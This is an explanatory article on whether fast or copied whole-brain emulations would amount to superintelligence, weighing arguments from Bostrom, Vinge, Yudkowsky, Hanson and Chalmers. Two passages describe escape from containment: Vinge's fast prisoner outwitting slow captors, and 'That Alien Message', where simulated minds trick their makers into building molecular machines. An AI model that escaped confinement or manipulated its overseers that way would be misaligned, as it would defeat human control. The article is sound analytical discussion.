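# Fast or copied brain emulations as a route to superintelligence

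## What it means to emulate, speed up and copy a mind

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of reproducing one person's brain in software, perhaps neuron by neuron, closely enough that the program would think, remember and decide much as that person does. An older and looser name for the idea is "uploading". Nobody has emulated a human brain, but writers have argued about the prospect since the late 1980s because software, unlike a living brain, can be sped up by running it on a faster computer and copied by anyone who has the file. An emulated mind might think a thousand times as fast as the original, or run as a thousand copies. The argument is about whether speed or copying alone would amount to superintelligence.

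### From brain to program

On the usual plan, technicians would preserve a brain, almost certainly a dead one, cut it into extremely thin slices and image them with electron microscopes. Software would trace each neuron through the images to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The builders would then give each neuron and each synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) a mathematical model of how parts of that type behave. A computer would run the emulation by updating every part from moment to moment, and a robot or virtual body would give it something to perceive and act on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) describes a range of approaches to machine intelligence and places this one at the end that copies biology most closely.

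Dead tissue lacks much of the information about how the living cells behaved. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a stage before mapping, in which researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal. They use the recordings to set the firing rates and synaptic properties that a wiring diagram does not reveal, and later to check the finished model.

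The plan does not call for a theory of intelligence. Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) compared it to "porting" a program, which a programmer can move to a new machine without understanding it, so long as he understands the language it was written in. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the fullest early study, treats as a hypothesis the claim on which the plan rests, that it is enough to have an inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes state. One could have both and still not know how the parts produce intelligence. Engineers who had copied a mind without understanding it would know in principle how to speed it up and multiply it, since both are largely matters of hardware, but they would not know how to make it cleverer, which is a slight difficulty for anyone hoping for superintelligence.

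### Emulation and simulation

In computing, an emulator is a program that mimics one machine's hardware on another, so that old software can run on a new computer. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the word, along with a distinction between simulation and emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues still use. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the internal processes that cause them, at some chosen level of detail.

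Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a diary. A large language model trained on everything one person has written in her diary may imitate her style and opinions very well, but it is still only a simulation of her. If asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will most likely make one up, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. A true emulation would find the memory, or report that it had none.

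Even a complete record of what a person senses and does over a lifetime would contain less information than a description of their synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that such a record would hold less than 2 × 10^14 bits. They compared this with at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, spread across about 10^22 possible connections between neurons. Storing each strength at a useful precision takes several bits, and the program also needs data on which two neurons each synapse joins.

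They also give the distinction a mathematical form. Let a brain have a state x at time t, receive inputs I and produce outputs O. Its behaviour then follows two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

The function f determines how one state of the brain leads to the next, and g determines the brain's outputs. A computer model has its own state X and functions F and G. If the model starts close to the brain's initial state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance, it is a simulation. It is also an emulation only if F is the same function as f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. The diary model might give the right outputs for a while with an F unrelated to the diarist's brain.

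The definition is too strict if taken literally, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original do different things. But brains are already noisy, and people remain themselves despite the noise. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, in which the model's errors must be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that passed would say things the original might well have said, but it would not predict exactly what the original will say.

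An emulation could fall short of that and still do useful work. In his 2014 book, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of emulation. A high-fidelity emulation has all the knowledge, skills and values of the original. A distorted one has some non-human dispositions but can do mostly the same intellectual labour. A generic one is rather like an infant, with none of the adult's memories but able to learn most of what people learn. A distorted emulation might work well as a researcher, even though it would be a poor way for someone to survive their own death.

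### Speed, copies and thinker-years

An emulation's speed factor is simulated time divided by clock time, so an emulation running in real time has a factor of one. Most detailed models of nervous tissue have had factors well below one. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom list a 1992 model of 1,200 neurons that took 325 minutes to simulate 1.5 seconds of activity, a factor of 1/13,000. The debate about superintelligence concerns factors far above one. Subjective time is time as it passes for the emulation. At 1,000×, an emulation lives through 1,000 subjective days, or about two years and nine months, in one day of clock time. The outside world seems correspondingly slower to it, so it waits nearly seventeen subjective minutes for a reply that takes one second to arrive.

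A new copy of an emulated mind needs no childhood or schooling, because it begins with everything the original knew when the copy was made. Hanson points out that the two minds are identical only at that moment and then diverge as their experiences differ.

Speed and number of copies can be compared using a common unit, the thinker-year, which is one year of thinking by one human mind. N copies running at speed factor s for T calendar years produce N × s × T thinker-years. A thousand copies running at human speed therefore produce 1,000 thinker-years per calendar year, as does one emulation running at 1,000× human speed. However, the longest chain of thought that any one copy can complete is s × T years, regardless of how many copies there are.

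| Arrangement | Thinker-years per calendar year | Longest chain of dependent steps, in subjective years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies at real time | 1,000 | 1 |
| 100 copies at 10× | 1,000 | 10 |
| One emulation at 1,000× | 1,000 | 1,000 |

How much it matters whether a mind is sped up or copied depends on the serial depth of the work, meaning the number of steps that must be done one after another because each needs the result of the last. A crowd of copies and a single fast emulation would finish reading a thousand manuscripts at about the same time. But in a long proof where every lemma depends on the one before, the copies cannot start on a lemma until one of them has proved the previous one, so most of them will have little to do. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives an everyday example. Someone running at ten times normal speed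 would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once would be only a little faster than one.

### What counts as superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book gives the usual definition of a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it is good at nothing else. Bostrom's 2009 essay had set a somewhat higher bar, requiring a general intelligence to outdo "the best human brains" in every significant domain. The difference matters for emulations, because a sped-up copy of a middling physicist might outperform most people and still not be obviously better at physics than Einstein was.

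Both wordings define the intellect by its performance and don't specify what it consists of or how it gets its results, so a fast human mind can in principle qualify, as can a machine unlike any brain. The 2014 definition also doesn't mention time, and this omission causes much of the disagreement. A mind running at 1,000× has an enormous advantage over its original on a hard problem with a deadline, but without the deadline it solves only what the original would have solved eventually, if the original could live that long and stay interested. Whether an emulation would be conscious is a separate question from what it could do.

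Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but several orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter.

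Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence is an emulation running on fast hardware. A large enough group of well-organised copies might form a collective superintelligence. Neither is automatically a quality superintelligence, but Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the other two. If he is right, which form comes first matters less than it seems to.

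### How the idea developed

The idea of replacing the brain piece by piece goes back at least to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined synthetic parts taking over from brain cells without any break in consciousness. The roboticist Hans Moravec brought the idea to a wide readership with *Mind Children* (1988), in which software takes over from a conscious brain one neuron at a time. Part of the appeal was that people would not be left behind by intelligent machines. In *After Life*, an adaptation of the book, Moravec (1989) saw little point in a long life spent listening to ultra-intelligent machines describe their discoveries in baby-talk.

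Moravec also estimated how much computing a brain does. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second, and a computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce the equivalent of one signal, which makes a billion instructions per second. He multiplied this by 10,000 to get ten trillion for the whole brain. The multiplier was a compromise, because the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. The estimate is for doing the brain's job by any efficient means, so it gives little indication of how much computing it would take to copy the brain's mechanism.

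In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced a distinction that much of the later argument depends on. He called a mind like ours that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would take more than speed, which he illustrated by imagining a dog's mind running very fast. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to the future.

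A year later Hanson asked what would happen if brain models arrived before anyone could write an intelligent program from scratch. He discussed speed, but found the most dramatic consequences in copying. If an emulated lawyer can copy herself for the price of the hardware, the supply of lawyers can grow as fast as factories can make computers. Sandberg and Bostrom credit him with the first look at the economics of copyable minds. Their own report, which came out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007, focused on engineering and left economics and philosophy aside. It set out what scanning, image analysis and modelling would have to achieve, and estimated the computing power needed at each level of detail. Bostrom's 2014 book then presented emulation as one of several paths to superintelligence, alongside artificial intelligence and biological enhancement.

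The engineering has advanced a lot since the 2008 report, but mostly in small animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of the roundworm *C. elegans* now reproduce some of its basic behaviours, and models built on the fruit fly's connectome predict how certain circuits for feeding and grooming respond. Work on mice and humans remains at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses measures about one cubic millimetre. It contains roughly 16,000 cells, and researchers have fully checked the tracing of 104 of them. Supercomputers have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but these were feasibility tests with simplified neurons, and none copied a particular person's brain.

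Because no emulation exists to study, writers still disagree about whether one could lead to superintelligence, and they hold five broad positions. Some think a human mind running fast enough would be a superintelligence, because it would outperform ordinary people at almost anything. Others agree with Vinge that better thinking differs in kind from more thinking, so neither speed nor numbers can substitute for it. A third group thinks a human mind can already understand anything, given enough time and memory, so no higher kind of thinking exists. Hanson describes an economy in which great numbers of emulations work, trade and compete without forming a single great mind. The last group expects different kinds of machines to reach superintelligence first and more cheaply, in which case emulations would come too late to matter much.

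## The view that a fast enough human mind is already superintelligent

The best-known statement of this view is in Bostrom's 2014 book. The emulation need not be any cleverer than the person it came from, only so much faster that nobody else can keep up. Bostrom writes that an emulation running 10,000 times as fast as a living brain would read a book in a few seconds and finish a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

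### Bostrom's figures

Most of the arithmetic is correct. At 10,000× human speed, an emulation would experience 40,000 hours in four hours. That is about 4.6 years, a normal length for a doctorate, including time for sleep. At the same speed, it would read a ten-hour book in 3.6 seconds. At a million times human speed, it would experience eight million hours in an eight-hour day, or 913 years, which is close to a millennium.

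The illustration that follows these figures is less accurate. Milan quotes it at length in *On the potential of superfast minds*. A friend drops a teacup, and the fast mind watches it sink towards the carpet for several hours while ordering a new cup, reading a couple of papers and taking a nap. A cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which is 75 minutes at 10,000×. A three-hour fall would require a drop of nearly six metres. The fast mind might not be able to order the replacement in time, because a web page that takes one second to load would keep it waiting for two and three-quarter hours. These errors don't affect the claim about intellectual work, though the web page is an example of the delays that the physical world would impose.

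The speed factors come from comparing electronics with neurons. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* makes the comparison for AI and allows a thousand transistor operations for each neural one, which still leaves a factor of at least 10,000. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* assumes brain-like circuits that compute a thought in about a thousand clock cycles, and gets a factor of a million, or a subjective year every thirty seconds. People who make the argument generally assume that real hardware could run a whole brain that fast, which is an engineering question.

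### The argument in steps

The argument has four premises:

1. A human mind can do intellectual work in virtually every domain, including work that nobody has done before.
2. An emulation of that mind can do the same work, and can still do it when it runs faster.
3. More work per day amounts to greater performance.
4. An intellect is superintelligent if its performance greatly exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains, however it gets its results.

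It follows that a fast enough emulation is a superintelligence. The argument is appealing largely because it assumes so little. Humans wrote all the existing theses, so the premise about human work is hard to deny. Nobody has to discover a better way of thinking, or even understand how humans think now. The argument also holds whether intelligence is one ability or many, since a faster computer speeds up all of them.

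People who think that better thinking differs in kind from more thinking, as Vinge did, reject the step from more work to greater performance. They say that extra hours don't help a mind with a problem that is beyond it. A more practical objection to the same step is that a fast mind might spend most of its time waiting for experiments. The premise that the emulation does the same work is also open to doubt, because a copy might not be accurate enough or might not stay sane after centuries of subjective time.

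Hanson's economy of emulations allows for an enormous increase in intellectual work, but it conflicts with the definition's reference to "an intellect" because a great many separate minds would do the work. Writers who expect other machines to reach superintelligence first can accept all four premises, since the argument is about what an emulation would be if somebody built one. The view that a human mind can understand anything, given time and memory, is also consistent with the premises. It strengthens the premise about human work and implies that a fast human mind with a good memory is about as good as a mind can be.

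### Faster brains and extra brains

A thousand people produce as many thinker-years in a year as one mind running a thousand times faster, yet people don't call a large university a superintelligence. Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* excludes companies and the scientific community. He argues that they are not intellects and that they do many things worse than a single brain, such as hold a conversation. Anyone who thinks speed is enough therefore needs a reason to expect more from a fast mind than from a large group of people.

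In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argues that time, as an economic resource, supplies serial depth. Most of what separates the twenty-first century from the eleventh is a long series of discoveries, many of which depended on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Adding people does not remove that dependence, and Yudkowsky thinks companies know this. Intel could have strained its budget to hire twice as many researchers, but it did not try to double the pace of new chips that way. He infers that the company expected its most valuable discoveries to build on others it had yet to make.

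He sees the same pattern in science as a whole. The number of scientists grew enormously in the twentieth century, yet in his judgement the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concludes that an extra decade is worth much more to science than extra people. Speeding up a brain in effect provides that extra time, which adding another brain does not.

*Superintelligence 5* reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. A single fast mind doesn't have to divide up its task or spend time communicating, as a group does, so it should do at least as well as a comparable group. It considers the objection that a group brings together different knowledge and approaches, and responds that one fast system could try different approaches at different times. This is more plausible for minds in general than for a particular human, who would bring the same habits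 to each attempt.

Yudkowsky admits that his evidence is partly an impression. It also concerns whole decades of history, in which people not only thought but also built instruments, ran experiments and trained students. Old professors also retired, which Max Planck considered the main way that new theories win. An emulation running at 10,000× would get the thinking time without these other developments. Yudkowsky recognises part of this problem when he remarks that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly be twice as frustrated about telescope time.

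His explanation for the poor return on extra scientists also weakens the comparison. He mainly blames scientific bureaucracy, which he does not think would hold back every kind of mind. Copies of one person might avoid some of it, so extra brains could contribute more than the history of science suggests.

### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's earlier story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about what very fast thinkers could do to slow ones. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that encodes a picture. The flickering stops after about six weeks and four million bits, and a second picture arrives ten years later. By the fourth picture, physicists understand the movements in the series so well that they learn little from it.

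Eventually the humans realise that they are living in a computer simulation whose rather slow-witted alien makers are trying to teach them to say "rock". They study the aliens' psychology, talk their way on to the alien internet and trick someone into mixing vials that arrive in the post, which produces molecular machines. The whole operation takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens. The humans therefore run about 60 billion times faster, and the ten years between pictures last about five thousandths of a second for the aliens.

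The story shows how helpless a slow opponent might be, but it is less useful as a test of speed alone because the humans also have almost every other advantage. A whole civilisation does the early work, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Later, only nine people run the planet at a time, but they are cloned supergeniuses, and a hundred million people take turns. That works out at about 45 years each, so nobody has to stay mentally fresh for longer than an ordinary career. The aliens are also stupid enough that their Einsteins might be no better than human undergraduates.

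The moral Yudkowsky draws is that even Einstein inferred only a minute fraction of what the available data allowed. If so, a fast thinker could make progress by getting more out of old observations while it waited for new ones. But the story does not show that an ordinary human mind would manage this, however long it had.

### Whether speed counts as intelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers would not accept Bostrom's conclusion even if the emulation performed as promised. In *The Singularity* (2010), he assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so making a mind faster, with no other relevant change, does not make it more intelligent. He also requires a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

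He accordingly separates two runaway processes that people often discuss together. In an intelligence explosion, machines design more intelligent machines, which design more intelligent ones again. In a speed explosion, human-level minds design faster processors and then run on them. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' subjective time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one and the third takes six months:

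2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings the designers would be running at 1,024 times their original speed, with about a day and a half left of the four years. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, but perhaps not until the designers were thinking extremely fast. By Chalmers's standard they would be no more intelligent than when they started. He takes this example from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, who by 2013 no longer thought that faster hardware would be a key factor, partly because he expected better algorithms to matter more.

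Chalmers also doubts that emulation by itself leads beyond human intelligence. He calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation has the same limitation, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. But he allows that emulations on fast hardware, or in large clusters, might find another route to greater-than-human intelligence much sooner than people would without them.

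Part of this disagreement with Bostrom is about words. Chalmers stipulates, without argument, that speed is separate from intelligence. He also proposes to measure intelligence entirely by behaviour, and behaviour takes time. In a three-hour examination, a fast mind and a clever one might hand in equally good papers, and the examiner could tell them apart only by removing the time limit. Whether an emulation was fast or clever would hardly matter to somebody competing against it for a patent, but it would matter a great deal to somebody hoping it could solve a problem that had defeated everyone else.

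### A fast but average mind

Even if speed counts towards performance, a fast mind is not obviously good at virtually everything, since an average mind sped up might still fail where a genius would succeed.

Speed would help an emulation even in conversation, which has to go at the other person's pace. At 10,000×, it could use a one-second pause to spend nearly three hours on its reply, and would probably seem witty. Speed could also make up for a lack of knowledge. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* compares an emulation with a person in a sealed room, borrowed from a Japanese cartoon, where a year passes for each day outside. The room is of limited use because its occupant is cut off from the world and still ages. He could earn several more degrees there, but he would spend his best years on them. An emulation could keep its internet connection and would not age, so it could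 reasonably take a dozen doctorates. At five years each, these would take a little over two days at 10,000×.

Some problems might defeat it however much it had studied, and a simple model gives an idea of what speed could do about them. Suppose a mind has a probability p of solving a problem in any one year of trying, and that each year's attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of success within n years is then

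1 − (1 − p)^n

An average researcher with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving the problem each year has about a 4 per cent chance over a forty-year career. An emulation of her running a million times faster would experience 913 years in an eight-hour working day, giving it a 60 per cent chance by the evening. If the annual chance is one in ten million, however, the emulation's chance that day is less than one in ten thousand. If she is incapable of forming the necessary idea, her annual chance is zero and extra time is useless. The model also overstates the benefit of speed, because one person's attempts are not really independent. Somebody who has spent a century on the wrong approach may well spend the next century on it too.

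A fast average mind would greatly outperform people wherever success depends mostly on hours worked, including in a large share of paid intellectual work. Whether that amounts to "virtually all domains" depends on how often an ordinary person's chance of success, p, is zero or close to it.

Bostrom's book also sets more demanding standards, which *Superintelligence 6* covers. One is the capability of human civilisation as a whole, and a still higher one is what he calls strong superintelligence. An emulation running at a million times human speed produces a million thinker-years a year, while the living population produces about eight billion. Few of those people are doing research, as Yudkowsky points out, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but outperforming everyone together is still much harder than outperforming any one person.

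### Who is emulated

The builders would have strong reason to scan somebody exceptional, because they would need only one scan and could run it as fast and as often as their hardware allowed. An exceptional mind should cost about as much to run as an average one. Yudkowsky notes that John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, had a brain not visibly much larger than anyone else's.

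Suppose the emulation is of an outstanding mathematician. In 2013 Yudkowsky gave theoretical mathematics as an example of a field where only the researchers' speed of thought limits progress, and he cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how deep such work can go. Wiles spent about seven years on the proof, so an equally gifted emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would need about two and a half days. In mathematics, it would meet even Bostrom's stricter standard of outperforming the best human brains, because it would match their ability and work far faster.

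The probability model also gives a rough estimate of how much extra speed can make up for less talent. If an outstanding mathematician has a one-in-five chance of solving a problem each year, she will need five years on average. A colleague with a one-in-a-thousand chance will need a thousand years, so an emulation of him would have to run at 200× human speed to match her. At a million times human speed, an emulation of her would solve the problem in under three minutes on average and an emulation of him in just under nine hours, both faster than any living rival. But if the colleague has no chance at all of solving a problem, running his emulation faster won't help, so the choice of whom to emulate matters most for problems like these.

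Choosing a great mathematician to emulate does much less for the emulation's performance in other fields. With a dozen more doctorates, it would know a great deal about biology and diplomacy but might still be a mediocre biologist and a poor diplomat. To get outstanding work in virtually all domains, the builders would probably have to emulate a number of outstanding people, and any resulting superintelligence would be a collective one. They could probably scan only people who had agreed before death to have their brains preserved.

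Even an emulation of a well-chosen mind might achieve less than expected. Yudkowsky describes a scenario, which he does not expect, in which a rebuilt von Neumann does much less interesting work than the original because earlier scientists have already made the easier discoveries. In that scenario, millions of von Neumanns would achieve only logarithmically more than one. Careful selection could also give an emulation the abilities of the best human mathematician, but not better ones. If a proof needed an idea that she could never have had, her emulation would not find it either.

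## The view that speed and numbers cannot replace better thinking

Vinge accepted that a sped-up human mind would be formidable. *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version of his symposium paper, considers whether people could keep a superintelligent machine locked up. He asks readers to imagine being confined to their homes, with little access to data, by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. He was confident that such a prisoner would work out how to escape after some years of thought. Five years of planning would seem to the captors like less than three minutes.

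Vinge nevertheless called this advantage "weak superhumanity". He thought the strong kind would take more than a faster clock, though he found it hard to say what else. He asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" could ever produce a humanlike idea in a dog's mind run on an extremely fast computer, and he plainly expected the answer to be no. The original paper added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. Vinge evidently thought the obstacle was how a dog's mind is organised, which a faster computer would not change.

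Vinge guessed that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech or writing allow, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. But elsewhere in the essay he relied on speed. He wrote that humans outdo natural selection because they can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster than evolution can test them. He expected machines that ran such trials faster still to bring a change as great as the one between the lower animals and humans. A large enough difference in speed may therefore look like a difference in kind, at least to the slower mind.

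### What the dog shows

Running a mind faster lets it solve problems sooner, but does not add to the set of problems it could eventually solve by its own thinking, given unlimited time. If a human could eventually find Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number, and a dog could not even with unlimited time, the two minds must differ in something other than speed.

This reasoning is valid, and few people would dispute the premise about dogs. The hundreds of millions of dogs now alive together live through roughly a thousand years every minute, yet they have made no visible progress in number theory. This is better evidence about numbers than about speed, because each dog dies after about a dozen years and what it has learned is lost. Still, nobody thinks short lives are the main reason for dogs' limitations.

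For the argument to extend to humans, there must be a possible mind B and a problem that belongs to R(B) but not to R(human). The dog example cannot establish this, because the existence of a mind below ours doesn't show that there could be one above. The problem must also remain out of reach when the human has paper, a library and a computer, since a sensible emulation would use them. And such problems must be fairly common, because Bostrom's 2014 definition requires a superintelligence to excel in virtually all domains, and a fast human mind could do that while failing to prove a few exotic theorems. Even if the dog argument applies to humans, it shows that there is a limit to what speed can achieve without showing that the limit is low.

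However, it is unrealistic to give each mind unlimited time. If a human mind would need a trillion years to solve a problem, it makes no practical difference that the problem belongs to R(human). A more useful version of the argument would allow each mind perhaps a thousand subjective years. Under that limit, a better mind could more easily have an advantage that speed cannot match, but the size of the advantage would depend on how fast the hardware is.

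### Twenty poodles

The phrase "by its own thinking" is needed because of an objection that Bostrom (1997) raised, not altogether seriously, in *Genius dogs*, a mailing-list message written long before his book. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation by following simple rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. An ordinary person with enough scrap paper, time and patience could do the same job, and Bostrom proposed giving it to twenty poodles.

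The poodles would learn to press with a paw in response to coloured lights. Their trainers would then upload them to an enormous computer and have them work through a program, one simple instruction at a time. The dogs would get bored at different moments, so the majority's answer would count, and any dog that disagreed would get a virtual electric shock. If the program simulated the brain of a human genius, the dogs would together produce works of genius.

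Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that the program would be the intelligent thing, whether a dog, a human or a robot carried out the steps. This seems right, and a person who worked through a superintelligent program by hand would likewise contribute patience but not the insight.

Bostrom later concedes much of this in *Forms of superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2014 book. He writes that a typical person with an IQ of 85 could learn to act as a Turing machine, but presumably could not develop general relativity independently or win a Fields Medal. The important measure is what a mind can achieve with finite memory and in reasonable time. His notes describe a brain emulation that needs 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second. A person doing one operation a second would take about 44 trillion years to simulate one second of that brain's activity. An emulation of that person running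 at a million times human speed would still take 44 million years.

### Quality superintelligence

Bostrom uses the term "quality superintelligence" for his version of strong superhumanity. He admits that the concept is murky, because nobody has met a mind of higher quality than the best human ones. He therefore explains it by analogy, as a mind at least as superior to humans as humans are to elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

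Other animals lack complex structured language, make few tools or none, plan poorly for the long term and have very limited abstract reasoning. Bostrom argues that neither speed nor numbers fully accounts for this. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains. Ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and people have trained chimpanzees and dolphins intensively, yet none of these animals has acquired such abilities, while small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of them. He concludes that much of the human advantage comes from particular features of the human brain.

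His second comparison is with people who lack one specific ability. People with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune but perform normally in most other respects. Some autistic people have striking difficulties with social understanding and none in other areas. Such cases suggest that some human talents depend on specialised circuitry as well as general processing power. If so, there may be other talents that no human has because no human brain contains the circuitry for them. Bostrom thinks a set of additions as useful as those that made language possible would make us superintelligent.

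A forty-year-old with amusia has heard music all her life and still cannot recognise a simple tune, so exposure alone evidently doesn't help. But she could identify a melody by measuring the pitch of each note and looking up the sequence in a catalogue. If that took three hours, an emulation of her running at 10,000× speed would finish in about a second, and a listener might never suspect that she lacked the ability. Speed can hide a missing ability wherever a slow procedure gives the same result. It is less clear what procedure would help her write a tune that other people wanted to hear.

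Bostrom treats quality as a separate form of superintelligence because he thinks it could solve problems that speed and numbers could not in practice, at least until a fast mind or a large group had built something cleverer. Such problems would have many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone could check separately, and progress might require a new way of representing the whole problem. He suggests that some kinds of art, strategy and scientific breakthrough may be examples, and speculates that philosophy has moved slowly because the human brain is unsuited to it.

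Bostrom is more sceptical of adding minds than of speeding one up. Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced its equal. But he allows that a speed superintelligence might solve problems that would defeat a loosely organised crowd. This concession is significant because it leaves open how much of the advantage of better thinking a single fast mind could match.

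Large populations can improve the quality of thinking in one way, by producing exceptional individuals. Bostrom imagines a planet, MegaEarth, with a million times as many people as Earth. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. But a million copies of an average physicist would include none, because copying doesn't create the variation that produces exceptional people.

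### Apes and children

Psychologists have tested the animal comparison by giving apes and young children the same problems. Herrmann, Call and colleagues compared chimpanzees and orangutans with children aged two and a half in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007). The study included 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, according to the news report *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007).

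*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* describes the 16 tasks the researchers used. Three of the six task groups concerned the physical world: keeping track of objects in space, comparing quantities, and understanding cause and effect. The other three concerned social learning, communication, and understanding what somebody else perceives or intends. In one task, an experimenter showed how to get food out of a tube. The children copied the method, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

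The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did far better than both ape species on the social ones. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann and colleagues argued that this does not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. An ape that merely thought faster would presumably have done better on both kinds of task, so the result fits Bostrom's claim that particular abilities matter. It also suggests that the earliest human advantage is in learning from other people, which would favour the view that culture explains most of the gap.

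The experiment did not test whether an ape's mind would do better if it ran for longer. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, four times as old as the children, and still did worse on the social tasks, but they had not spent those years practising them. Some of the social tasks also involved following a human's gaze or interpreting a human's actions, which may have favoured the children.

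The equal scores on the physical tasks are also easy to misread, because they compare largely grown apes with toddlers. Humans can do physics as adults, and the experiment cannot show how much of that progress comes from a maturing brain and how much from school. The tests may also be too easy to reveal the deepest differences. Other researchers have since found that ravens perform much like great apes on similar tasks, yet few people would conclude that ravens and apes have equally powerful minds.

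Culture and individual ability may be hard to separate in any case. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. They tested both in zoos with similar living conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems and explored objects less roughly. The researchers suggest that a species with more chances to learn from others evolves better learning in general, including when an animal works alone. If so, a long history of culture would itself have improved the human brain, and both explanations of the human advantage would be partly true.

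### Exceptional people

The differences among humans are much smaller, but they matter more for deciding whether an average mind could make up for its limitations with time. Bostrom cites Anne Roe's 1953 study of 64 eminent scientists, whose median cognitive ability was three to four standard deviations above the general average, well above what is usual even among scientists. If ability follows a normal curve, about one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above the average, and about one in 32,000 is at least four. He also cites a 2013 study by Kell and colleagues, in which people with the most exceptional scores were more likely to earn patents and succeed in business than people with slightly less exceptional ones.

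These findings suggest that extra ability remains useful even near the top of the range, but they do not show that time is a poor substitute for it. Neither study gave the less able people longer to work, and a career lasts only a few decades. The measures of success are also biased towards speed. A patent goes to one inventor, and scientific reputation goes largely to whoever publishes first, so someone who reached every result a year late might look much less able than her rivals. Roe's figures might have been much the same if the eminent scientists had differed from their colleagues only in speed.

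People who are sure that more time would not help have mostly relied on intuition. Hal Finney, quoted in Hara Ra's *Re: Genius dogs* (1997), argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long or hard they thought. This is very plausible, but those are two of the most extraordinary achievements in science. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader gives the structure of DNA as an opposite example. Watson and Crick were racing groups around the world to find it, and the reader thinks anyone with the right tools would have succeeded within months. A fast but ordinary mind could make most important discoveries if most of them are like the structure of DNA, but not if they are more like relativity.

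### Language, writing and culture

Defenders of speed reply that a human, unlike a dog, can keep notes, invent notation, and return to an old problem with new methods. A dog cannot write anything down, so it would begin its thousandth year with little more than it could remember from the others. Schoolchildren now do calculations that would have troubled the best mathematicians of antiquity, although human brains have hardly changed since then. What a person can work out therefore depends on accumulated tools as well as on the brain, and a thousand years of human thought could add to those tools.

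Culture also weakens one of Bostrom's examples. He uses isolated hunter-gatherer bands to show that many human abilities do not depend on large numbers of people. In a note, he accepts that such a band may have inherited its language and tools from a much larger population, and that its ancestors are in effect part of its collective intelligence.

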